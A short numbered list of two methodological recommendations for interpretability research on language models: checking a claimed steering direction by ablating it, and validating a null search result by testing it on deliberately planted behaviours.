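6. To claim that the model uses the direction, remove it on prompts where the behaviour occurs without steering. Somebody has to identify those prompts, and removing a comparable direction should have less effect.
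7. If a search finds nothing, test it on planted behaviours of the kind in question and report how many it finds. The people who plant them supply the labels.
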